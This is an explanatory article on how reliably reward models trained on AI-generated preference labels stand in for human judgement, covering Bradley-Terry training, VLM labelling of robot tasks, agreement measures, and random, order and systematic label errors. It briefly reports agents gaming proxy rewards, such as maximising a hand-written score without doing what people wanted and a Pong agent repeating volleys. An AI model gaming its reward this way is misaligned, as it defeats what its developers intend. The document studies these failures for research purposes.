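# How reliably reward models trained on AI-generated labels stand in for human judgement of AI behaviour

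## Reward models and the move from human to AI labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a record of what an AI system did and returns a numerical score for how good the behaviour was. Developers use the score mainly in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system (the agent) tries things out and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They also use it to choose the best of several outputs or to flag bad behaviour in a system already in use.

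Some tasks don't need a reward model because an ordinary program can compute the score, for example by checking who won a chess game. It is harder to write a program that scores how well a table has been cleaned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues warned that a simple hand-written score for this kind of task often produces behaviour that maximises the score without giving people what they wanted. They instead had people judge examples of behaviour and trained a model on those judgements.

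Since then, developers have handed much of the judging to large AI models. A large model labels examples, and a smaller model learns to reproduce those labels and then does the scoring. The smaller model's scores can stand in for human judgement only as far as the large model judges as people would and the smaller model judges as the large one would.

### From a recorded attempt to a score

In one task from *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm has to pull open a drawer. At first the arm moves mostly at random. Software records each attempt as a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions. In attempt A, the gripper might hook the handle and pull the drawer out a few centimetres, while in attempt B it might bump the cabinet and leave the drawer shut. A judge would compare the two and label A as better. The two attempts and the label make a preference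 pair.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their absolute scores. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds.

The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour; the score of a clip is the sum over its moments. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons and a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Writing r(A) for the score of attempt A:

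P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a single pair, this loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the observed label.

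Say a half-trained model scores attempt A at 1.2 and attempt B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the judge picks A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The judge does pick A, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The slope of the loss tells the training algorithm to push the two scores apart with a force of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the algorithm could move the scores directly, with a step size of 0.5, attempt A would go up to about 1.36 and attempt B down to about 0.24, and the predicted probability would rise to 0.75. (A real update changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar-looking attempts move as well. That is how the model comes to score behaviour that nobody has labelled.)

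Now suppose the judge mistakenly picks B. The loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the force is 0.69 in the wrong direction, more than twice the force of a correct label on this pair. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the fit to the labels unchanged, so comparisons can determine only relative scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. A score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. A model could rank every attempt at the drawer correctly, and its scores would still not show which attempts were acceptable, so a developer who wants an alarm has to use other evidence to set the threshold.

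The reward model then scores each new attempt to open the drawer. The learning algorithm makes high-scoring motions more frequent, so the arm starts to reach for the handle more often. These attempts also supply new pairs for labelling. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

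### Who does the labelling

The 2017 work used human labellers, with a reward model to reduce the amount of feedback they had to give. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and it would be too expensive to have a person watch all of it. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to the results of the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks, and it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Even so, labelling was no longer a small cost compared with computing. For the Atari games, the team estimated that about 5,000 labels cost $36 at minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computer time.

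Language models increased the need for human labels, since training an assistant this way typically takes tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of this human labelling with AI labelling. A language model, prompted with short written principles, supplied 182,831 comparisons of which response was less harmful, while people still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers trained a single reward model on both sets.

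A year later, *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to NetHack, a dungeon game that prints short messages such as "The door opens." on some of its screens. The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages without seeing the screens, with the option of choosing neither. The researchers trained a small network to reproduce these preferences and used it to reward the game-playing agent, which never queried Llama 2.

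In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one set of reward models only on AI labels, for summaries and dialogue, and compared the outcome with training on human labels. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. They used the language model's probabilities for the two possible answers to make soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Training on a soft label of 0.6 pushes the two responses' scores apart only until the gap reaches ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, so an uncertain judgement leaves a small gap. A hard label, which records only the preferred response, keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as training lasts.

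Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The teacher model supplies the labels, and the student model learns to reproduce them. A student that scores behaviour is also called a learned grader.

For a task involving a drawer, a text-only teacher needs a person or another system to describe the scene first. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images or video along with text, so they don't need that description. Wang and colleagues had a VLM compare camera images of the task directly. Later systems give the VLM more visual information. In *CoRe* (2026), the VLM compares videos, with a start image and a goal image for reference, and training leaves out the pairs that the VLM marks as incomparable.

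Even when an AI produces most of the labels, a small number of human judgements can determine which of them a reward model is trained on. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that an uncalibrated VLM gives too much credit for surface progress and misses failures of execution. They collected 100 human comparisons of a humanoid robot's recorded attempts and had a VLM propose several sets of step-by-step scores for each attempt. They then kept the sets whose totals best matched the human choices and trained the reward model on those.

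### Why train a student at all

A developer could skip the student and use the teacher's score for every attempt as the reward, but the usual objection is that this takes too long. In *RoboAlign-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a teacher of about 8 billion parameters to score computer-generated videos of robots handling objects, and a student of about 98 million parameters to reproduce the scores. On one graphics processor, the teacher takes around 2.8 seconds per video and the student 20 milliseconds. By their estimate, scoring 1,000 training steps with 16 videos each would take the teacher between 3.3 and 12.5 hours, depending on how many videos it scores in parallel, and the student a little over five minutes.

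A student also gives the agent a finer signal. A teacher that only chooses between two images doesn't show how far apart they are, and many of its raw scores would be identical. The student is fitted to thousands of these choices and places every image on a continuous scale, so a drawer two centimetres open can score slightly higher than a drawer one centimetre open. But when Wang and colleagues traced their learned reward along a successful attempt, they found it noisy, with many local minima where the score dips even though the robot is making progress.

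Neither advantage makes a student necessary. Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model scores each response directly during training. This removes one round of copying, and also the risk that the student becomes less accurate as the agent's behaviour drifts away from the examples the student learned from. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the agent on a VLM's preferences without a reward model. The VLM sees only three frames from each stretch of behaviour, because thirty would make every query much slower. The case for a student presumably weakens as teachers become faster to run, but a 140-fold difference in speed is still a reason to use one.

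### Measuring agreement

When a student grader learns from a teacher's labels, its "accuracy" can mean three things. Comparing the student with the teacher shows how closely it reproduces the teacher's judgements. Comparing the teacher with humans shows how good the labels were. Comparing the student with humans shows whether its scores reflect what people think of the behaviour, which is what anyone relying on the grader needs to know.

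How well a student matches its teacher, and how well the teacher matches humans, do not determine how well the student matches humans. Suppose a student matches its teacher on 90% of pairs and the teacher matches human judges on 80%. If the student differs from the teacher only on pairs the teacher had right, it matches the humans on just 70%. If it differs only on pairs the teacher had wrong, it matches them on 90%, more than the teacher does. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between student and teacher, and of 0.89 between teacher and human scores on 50 test videos (1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together). Even if both figures came from the same videos, the correlation between student and humans could mathematically be anywhere from about 0.57 to almost 1.

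The most common measure for preference pairs is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader gives the higher score to the example that the human judge preferred. Guessing gets 50%. For summaries, Lee and colleagues found that the teacher agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs and the student on 74.2%. These figures come from different sets of examples, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost in distillation. The teacher's set contained only pairs on which the human annotators had been highly confident, and those are probably easier.

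Safety monitoring usually calls for a verdict on a single example, and there plain accuracy can mislead badly. Imagine 100 clips of a robot closing a drawer near a person's hand. A human judge and a grader each mark every clip safe or unsafe:

| | Human: safe | Human: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: safe | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Grader: unsafe | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 86 + 4 = 90 clips, an accuracy of 90%. A grader that passed every clip without looking would also score 90%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieve:

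κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own totals but assigned the verdicts at random. Here that is 0.92 × 0.90 for "safe" plus 0.08 × 0.10 for "unsafe", or 0.836. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader that passes everything gets exactly 0. Kappa still combines missed violations and false alarms into one number. The table shows them separately, with the grader missing 6 of the 10 violations and raising false alarms on 4 of the 90 safe clips. For preference pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is about one half and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so 78% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.56.

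All of these measures treat the human verdict as correct, but humans disagree with one another. For the summaries that Lee and colleagues used, a 2020 estimate put agreement between annotators at 73–77%. A grader could match a single annotator more often than that. If each annotator independently gives the majority's answer with the same probability q on every pair of summaries, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and agreement of 75% implies that q is about 0.85. A grader that always gave the majority's answer would then match a single annotator about 85% of the time, and no grader could do better under those assumptions.

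## How a vision-language model labels behaviour

The drawer task from the previous section belongs to RL-VLM-F, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. This section describes its procedure in full because later systems reuse its prompts or use it as a baseline. The developer writes one short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The software then collects images, the VLM labels them, and the reward model and the agent learn from the labels, all without further human input.

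### From two images to a label

At the start the agent moves at random and the reward model is untrained. The software stores a camera image of each step. On the drawer task it pauses every 4,000 steps, draws 40 pairs of stored images at random and sends each pair to the VLM, up to a total of 20,000 pairs.

The VLM receives a single image for each piece of behaviour, with no video or list of actions. This restricts the method to tasks where a still picture shows how far the agent has got. The picture also may not show how the agent acted, such as whether an arm eased a drawer open or wrenched it.

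The VLM answers two prompts about each pair of images. In response to the analysis prompt, it describes in ordinary sentences what each image shows and whether the two differ in achieving the goal. The labelling prompt repeats the questions and includes that reply, and the VLM answers with a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the reply expresses uncertainty or describes no difference.

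The labelling prompt doesn't include the images, and Wang and colleagues point out that a text-only model could answer it. The label can reflect only what the VLM wrote in its analysis. If the VLM describes both drawers as "partly open", a two-centimetre difference between them is lost before labelling starts. Even so, on three of the four tasks used for the comparison, the two-step version did better than a single prompt that asked for the label directly.

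The software discards the pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest, using the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section. Because each example is one image, its score is the reward model's output for that image.

The agent learns largely from stored experience, in which each step has a reward computed by an older version of the reward model. After every update to the model, the software therefore rescores the whole store before the agent resumes practising. Otherwise the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards for the same behaviour. The cycle then repeats with images from a slightly better agent.

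### What counted as a correct label

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. For comparison, they trained other agents in the same way but took the preference labels from each simulator's reward function, a program that reads the exact positions of the objects. The agents trained on VLM labels matched or beat these agents on six tasks and did worse only on folding the cloth, although the reward function's labels should in theory have set the upper limit.

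On the cube task, training with the vision-language model's (VLM's) labels worked better than training with the programmed reward. The researchers suspect the programmed reward was the problem because it gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it into a hole. The VLM was given only the goal of minimising the distance between the cube and the hole.

That result makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because the team also used the programmed reward to decide which labels were correct. No person judged the pairs, so the figures measure how often the teacher agrees with the program rather than with human judges. Where the program rewards something irrelevant, a sensible label counts as an error.

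With that proviso, the VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones on every task. The team sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress. As the difference grew, accuracy generally rose, and errors and undecided answers became rarer. This trend was clearest for the pole, the drawer and the football.

For the three tabletop tasks (drawer, football and cube), the team also made the robot transparent so that the VLM could focus on the object, and moved the camera to put the object near the centre. They suggest that image-editing software could remove the arm from images of a real robot. Hiding the arm is reasonable if the only question is whether the drawer is open, but it prevents the VLM from labelling anything the arm itself does, such as knocking into the cabinet or closing on someone's hand.

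### Scores, pairs and ratings

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1, then training a reward model to predict the scores. This did worse on every task than asking the VLM to compare pairs of images. On drawer opening, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout a successful attempt.

They attribute this to the VLM giving most of the training images a score of 0, which meant the reward model could keep its error low by predicting 0 every time. Suppose 97 images out of 100 score 0 and the other three score 0.5. A model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.0075, so training has little error to correct. An agent that gets no reward also has no reason to pull the handle, so new images will mostly show a shut drawer as well. Training on pairs prevents this shortcut, because a reward model that gives every image the same score assigns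 a probability of 0.5 to every pair where the VLM preferred one image, and its loss stays at 0.69 even if both drawers are nearly shut.

Scores that do vary can still misrepresent progress from one moment to the next. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that nothing trains a VLM to keep its scores smooth or calibrated across consecutive robot states. If a steadily opening drawer gets 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.4, the last step looks like a setback. In the *CLIFT* work on humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-5.5 produce twelve different sequences of 0–100 scores for each attempt and using their human comparisons to choose among them.

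A pairwise choice records which attempt won, but not how much better it was or whether either attempt was acceptable.

Turning the choices into a single score per image assumes that all images can be ranked from worst to best. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a task that has no such ranking, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Every position is ahead of the one before it, so no fixed set of scores can reward each step forward. Agents trained on single-image scores failed, but agents succeeded when the reward model compared two moments and judged whether the later one was an improvement.

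For most tasks the team combined the two kinds of reward, training both models on the same VLM labels. The comparing model takes the current image and the one from 16 steps earlier, and gives +1 for progress, −1 for a step back and 0 when the comparison is inconclusive. On the task of milking a cow in the video game Minecraft, the combined reward led to success in 95% of test episodes, compared with 50% for RL-VLM-F. Those figures come from only three training runs with five test episodes each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

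Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for ratings over comparisons in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their method, ERL-VLM, shows the VLM one example of behaviour at a time and asks for a grade such as bad, average or good. They argue that a choice between two examples carries little information, so a reward model needs many of them, and that each comparison costs about twice as much as a rating because the query contains two examples. When the examples are about equally good, the VLM may report a difference that doesn't exist. If it abstains, as RL-VLM-F allows, the query produces no preference to train on.

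The advantage showed most clearly when labels were scarce. In a simulated kitchen with 20 tasks and 1,500 queries in all, or 75 per task, agents trained on ratings learned the tasks and agents trained on pairs almost entirely failed. On drawer opening, with 10,000 queries for the one task, the two formats did about equally well. (In their hands RL-VLM-F also did worse on the football task than Wang and colleagues had reported, so part of the gap there may come from the rerun.)

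To turn grades into rewards, ERL-VLM adds up the predicted rewards over a clip and rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1. Boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on up to 1 divide that range into one interval per grade. The predicted probability of grade i is proportional to

e^(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the grade whose interval contains R gets the highest probability. The method sets the boundaries so that each interval contains the same share of clips as its grade has in the current training batch.

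This works badly early in training, when nearly everything the agent does is bad. A batch with only one grade doesn't show where the boundaries should go, and the reward model gradually comes to predict "bad" for everything, much as the raw-score model came to predict zero. Luu and colleagues therefore include every grade in each batch, give rare grades more weight, and use a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

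The number of grades matters too. Two grades worked best for the cube, which is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer, which can be half open. Using four grades gave worse results on both tasks. When the team sent the VLM the same images ten times with its randomness setting at zero, the grades still varied somewhat. With four grades, the VLM sometimes rated a fully successful attempt at the drawer task "bad" or "very bad".

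Some developers use a progress score for a whole attempt, usually from 1 to 5. Unlike a pairwise choice, a score is meant to mean the same thing for every attempt, but it doesn't distinguish between two attempts that get the same score. In tests in *RoboReward* (2026), GPT-5 mini's scores were off by 0.69 points on average.

People seem to agree more with a VLM's choices between two attempts than with its scores. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that pairwise labels matched human experts' rankings more closely than 1–5 scores did. In about 20% of the training pairs that had both kinds of label, the attempt that won the direct comparison had the lower score.

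When the scores contradict the comparisons, the method keeps the comparisons and changes the scores. Suppose the comparisons rank four attempts from worst to best, and the scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The new scores, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no longer contradict the ranking, but part of that consistency comes from no longer distinguishing between the middle two attempts.

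Ratings seem better for a developer with few queries and many tasks. For reproducing how people would rank behaviour, the evidence so far favours pairwise comparisons. However, a three-grade rating differs from a 1–5 score, and none of these studies compared three-grade ratings with human rankings.

### How often the labels are wrong

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* reports that 20–30% of the labels from Google's Gemini were wrong. Gemini labelled 10,000 comparisons on each of four simulated tasks, and its labels were checked against correct answers from the simulator. Its accuracy was about 70% for opening a drawer, opening a door and sweeping a cube into a hole, and 81% for sliding a plate into a goal.

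Chen, Chen and colleagues tested ten models on ten tasks, with 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best overall, with accuracies from 0.70 for moving a glass of water to 0.91 for balancing a pole. GPT-4.1-nano ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. With 100 pairs, a measured accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference, and Gemini's figures came from more than one prompt. Its 0.70 for the glass of water came from a prompt that first had it describe both images. The short prompt that the team later used for training gave 0.58. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, went from 0.58 to 0.90 on milking a cow when the prompt asked whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal, yes or no, instead of which image was better. A developer can't assume that a prompt chosen on one task will work on another.

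Chen, Chen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a vote that the second image was not better, which was the right answer for half the pairs, so a model that always abstained would score 0.50. Google's small open model Gemma 3 scored exactly 0.50 on seven of the ten tasks, the same score it would get by giving one fixed answer every time. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption, was right on only 7% of the drawer pairs. That is too low to result from guessing, so CLIP must have been detecting a real difference between the images and systematically ranking them backwards.

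*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used smaller models to save money, since its training method can tolerate poor labels. The 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 labelled 48% to 59% of comparisons correctly across four tabletop tasks. In a simulated kitchen, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL labelled 60% correctly for a light switch, 70% for a stove burner and 75% for a microwave.

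Several of these studies use the same simulated tasks, so their results can stand side by side:

| Study and labelling model | Label | Drawer | Cube into hole | Football | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, Gemini | Pairs of short clips | 70% | 69% | – | 70% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pairs of images | 84% | 87% | 87% | – |
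| Müller and Kudenko, Ovis2 | Pairs of images, both orders | 48% | – | – | 49% |
| Luu and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ratings | 65% | 90% | 67% | – |

The drawer accuracies range from 48% to 84%, and the choice of model explains only part of that range. Accuracy is higher on a test set full of easy pairs than on one full of near-ties. Chen, Chen and colleagues centred the object in the picture, while Müller and Kudenko used the simulator's default camera view. The ratings row instead measures whether "good" and "bad" matched success and failure along a successful attempt, leaving out the "average" grades. One study's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate another developer's labels will be, even on a task with the same name.

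Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but it's hard to say how many fewer. GPT-5-mini scored 78% overall in the *TrustRoboReward* tests, but that figure combines pairwise choices, 1–5 scores and questions about what a video shows, so it can't be compared with the pair accuracies in the table.

### Where the errors come from

Near-identical images are the best-documented cause. Random sampling produces many of them, especially early on, when most pictures show a drawer that hasn't moved. The option to abstain should help, and it seems to have helped on the plate-sliding task, where Gemini called 36% of the pairs equal and was more accurate than on the other three tasks. On the drawer task, it called only 3% equal and was right on 70%. But Müller and Kudenko found that models tended to abstain less on tasks where they were more accurate.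 A low abstention rate alone doesn't show whether the pairs are easy or the model is overconfident.

Some errors come from details that the image hides or leaves out. A fixed camera gives a flat view, and the gripper may cover the handle. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a reward model trained on robot videos, says such models can't detect properties like contact forces and grasp stability until they have visible effects. A loose grip and a firm one may look alike until the object falls. Better image recognition wouldn't solve this, because the image doesn't contain the necessary information.

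In other cases the information is there, but the VLM fails to interpret it. Gemini Pro judged a folded cloth so poorly that Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4V for that task. They attribute the failure to the more complex visual reasoning that cloth may require. Müller and Kudenko had to specify in the goal description that the light switch was on the panel above the stove and that the relevant burner was the top left one. They also suspect that Ovis2 did badly on the drawer and the door because both look odd. The drawer is bright green, and the door is solid black with a strangely shaped handle. Training on robot data does not guarantee better judgement, since a Gemini model built for robotics came only 11th of 22 in *RoboReward*'s test of progress scores.

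Some other labels counted as errors may be reasonable judgements. Müller and Kudenko describe a pair in which one robot has a firm grip on the object but has barely moved it, while the other has moved it closer to the goal and then lost its grip. Either could reasonably count as better. Their program ranks the two by the object's distance from the goal, and uses the gripper's position only to break ties. If a VLM labelled the firm grip as better, that label would count as wrong, though many people might agree with it. Nobody has measured how many of the 20–30% of "wrong" labels are of this kind. A label can also count as correct because it matches the program's, even though a person would reject it.

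A vision-language model's answer can depend on which image comes first. For each task, Müller and Kudenko paired up 100 images and tested every pair in both orders, making 10,000 comparisons. A model that ignored the order would pick the second image about half the time. Ovis2 picked it in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the task. Qwen3-VL had a weaker bias, towards the first image on two kitchen tasks and towards the second on the other.

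The published counts show that Ovis2's output depended little on the images. On a window-opening task, it judged 4,950 different pairs in both orders and picked the first image only 639 times. An image that wins in both orders is shown first once and second once, so at most 639 pairs (13%) can have had the same winner both times. For the other 87% or more, swapping the images changed which one won, so one answer was right and the other wrong, whatever the images showed.

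Accuracy on that task was still 54.7%, slightly better than the 49.5% a model would get by always picking the second image. The difference has to come from the few consistent verdicts, at least nine in ten of which must have been right. A developer could therefore ask about every pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same, which would give a small set of good labels but take twice as many queries.

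Asking in both orders removes errors caused by the order, but not those where the model misreads the drawer the same way every time. Accuracy on the drawer task was 47.7%, below what a fixed answer would score, and the same arithmetic implies that the consistent verdicts were wrong more often than right.

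## How labelling errors enter the learned reward model

Some of Ovis2's mistakes came from the order of the images, and others seem to have come from misreading them. An accuracy figure counts both kinds equally, but they affect the reward model trained on the labels differently. Random errors weaken the reward model's scores, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. If the errors instead follow some feature of the behaviour, the reward model learns them as part of its scoring, and more labels only reinforce them.

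### Random errors

Suppose human judges would prefer attempt A to attempt B with probability p, and the teacher reverses their verdict with probability e, whatever the two attempts look like. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the human verdict is A and the teacher keeps it, which has probability p(1 − e), or the human verdict is B and the teacher reverses it, which has probability (1 − p)e. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

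p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

For p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, so A still gets most of the labels. Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, and a student with enough labels scores A above B. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the student learns the reverse order.

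Labelling errors shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for two attempts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often one attempt is preferred to the other. If people prefer an attempt 90% of the time, the gap is 2.20. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, the labels favour that attempt only 74% of the time, and the gap falls to 1.05. At that error rate, even an attempt that people always prefer can't lead by more than ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

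Random flips shrink large gaps most. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads a third attempt, C, by the same amount, A leads C by 4.39. After the flips, the labels imply that A leads B by 1.05, B leads C by 1.05 and A leads C by 1.34. No single scale can fit all three leads, because the first two add up to 2.10, so the student's scores can only approximate them. If every pair gets the same number of labels, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores still give the right ranking, because they rank attempts by how often they win, and random flips pull every attempt's winning share towards one half by the same factor. If some pairs get more labels than others, the right ranking is not guaranteed.

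The number of labels needed rises steeply with the labelling error rate, e. For two attempts of nearly equal quality, it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when e is 20% and 25 when e is 40%.

Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of random errors. They replaced their VLM with a program that generated correct labels and reversed a fixed share of them, then trained agents to open a door, with 20 runs at each setting. Agents learned faster as the labels improved, and the gain was visible once 60% of the labels were right. Even with every label wrong, the agents eventually learned the task, but they also received a correct reward for opening the door. The learned score was used only for potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for moving to a higher-scoring state and penalises it for moving back. This kind of shaping can change how fast an agent learns but not which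 behaviour is best. An agent trained only on the learned reward lacks these protections.

### Systematic errors

Now suppose the teacher gives extra credit for a feature that people don't care about, such as a gripper that stays close to the drawer's handle. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write this as a bonus θ added to the true reward r of any example that has the feature. With δ equal to 1 for examples with the feature and 0 for the rest, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

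P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ(δ(A) − δ(B)))

Suppose attempt A is truly better than attempt B by 0.5, but the teacher adds a bonus of 1 for a feature that only B has. People would choose A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. With the bonus, the gap becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the teacher chooses A with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The scores that best fit the teacher's labels are the true reward plus the bonus, so a student that learns perfectly scores B 0.5 higher than A.

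More data makes this worse. A student that followed a single label would get the order right 38% of the time. If it followed the majority of 11 independent labels, it would be right about 20% of the time, and with 101 labels, less than 1% of the time. But its agreement with the teacher would increase, so a developer who compared the student only with the teacher would think the student was improving.

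The bonus cancels out when both attempts have the feature or neither does, and it doesn't change their order when the true gap is larger than 1. The verdict is wrong only when the worse attempt has the feature and is worse by less than 1. A test set with few such pairs would barely reveal the problem.

Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias of this size to test how training would change it. They ended each response in a text dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who gave an average bonus of about 1 to the favoured kind of name. They then trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model used both kinds of name equally often before training, and afterwards its probability of using the favoured kind was 0.96. Training therefore amplified the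 preference, since a bonus of 1 leads annotators to choose the favoured name in only 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. In theory, a bonus of θ, if fully learned, multiplies the odds of the favoured feature by e^(θ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model and is usually well below 1.

Labels alone can't reveal a bias that every annotator shares. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the probability of every judgement stays the same if the true reward of everything with a given feature rises by some amount and every annotator's bonus for that feature falls by the same amount. Comparing annotators therefore shows only how their biases differ. A developer with a single AI annotator can't make that comparison, so detecting the annotator's bias requires evidence from outside its labels, such as human judgements.

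### Order bias and content bias

A preference for the second image is also systematic, but a developer can turn it into random error by shuffling the order. Suppose image A is better by 0.5 and the teacher adds a bonus of 2 to whichever image comes second. If A always comes first, the teacher picks it with probability σ(0.5 − 2) = 0.18, and the student learns the wrong order. If A comes second half the time, the teacher picks it with probability σ(0.5 + 2) = 0.92 in those cases. The average probability is then 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of 0.21, so the student learns the right order but less than half the true gap.

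However large the position bonus, the probability of choosing A, averaged over both image orders, stays above one half whenever A is truly better, and the student cannot learn which image came first because it scores one image at a time. Müller and Kudenko give this as the reason their method coped with Ovis2's order bias. Opposite labels on similar pairs pull the learned scores towards zero, but their shaping reward needs only the order of the scores. On the window task, 54.7% of the labels were right. Random errors at that rate would shrink the gap between the preference probability and one half to about a tenth of its true size, but the agents still learned faster than agents without the labels.

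The shuffling has to be independent of the content. If the software always puts the newer attempt second, a preference for the second image becomes a preference for newer attempts, which the student can learn to recognise. Shuffling also doesn't remove a bias towards images that show the gripper near the handle, because the gripper stays in its image when the two are swapped.

### Errors that depend on the pair

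Most teachers probably fall between the two models above, with an error rate that varies from pair to pair but is not tied to one simple feature. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines a noise function N(A, B), the probability that the pair (A, B) is labelled wrongly. Random error is the special case in which N is the same for every pair. The paper calls all other error feature-dependent noise.

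The researchers trained simulated robots on three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks (hammering, sweeping an object into a hole and pressing a button). A program supplied correct preferences, and they corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them in different patterns. Most of their tests used RIME, a published method for finding wrong labels. RIME keeps a label that roughly matches the reward model's current prediction and reverses one that strongly contradicts it. The table gives the average final score over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong, on tasks where the maximum is 1,000.

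| Pairs that get wrong labels | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements, by raw distance | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar movements, by a neural network's summary | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Large difference in joint torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Near-equal scores and similar raw movements | 369 | 295 | 156 |
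| Near-equal scores and similar summaries | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Near-equal scores and different torque | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Pairs chosen to slip past RIME | 550 | 408 | 85 |

For the cheetah and the quadruped, every pattern of errors did more damage than random errors at the same rate, but for the walker most patterns did less. Across the four error rates, patterned errors gave a lower average than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons. The runs varied a lot, often with a standard deviation above 100, so any one of these differences could be due to chance.

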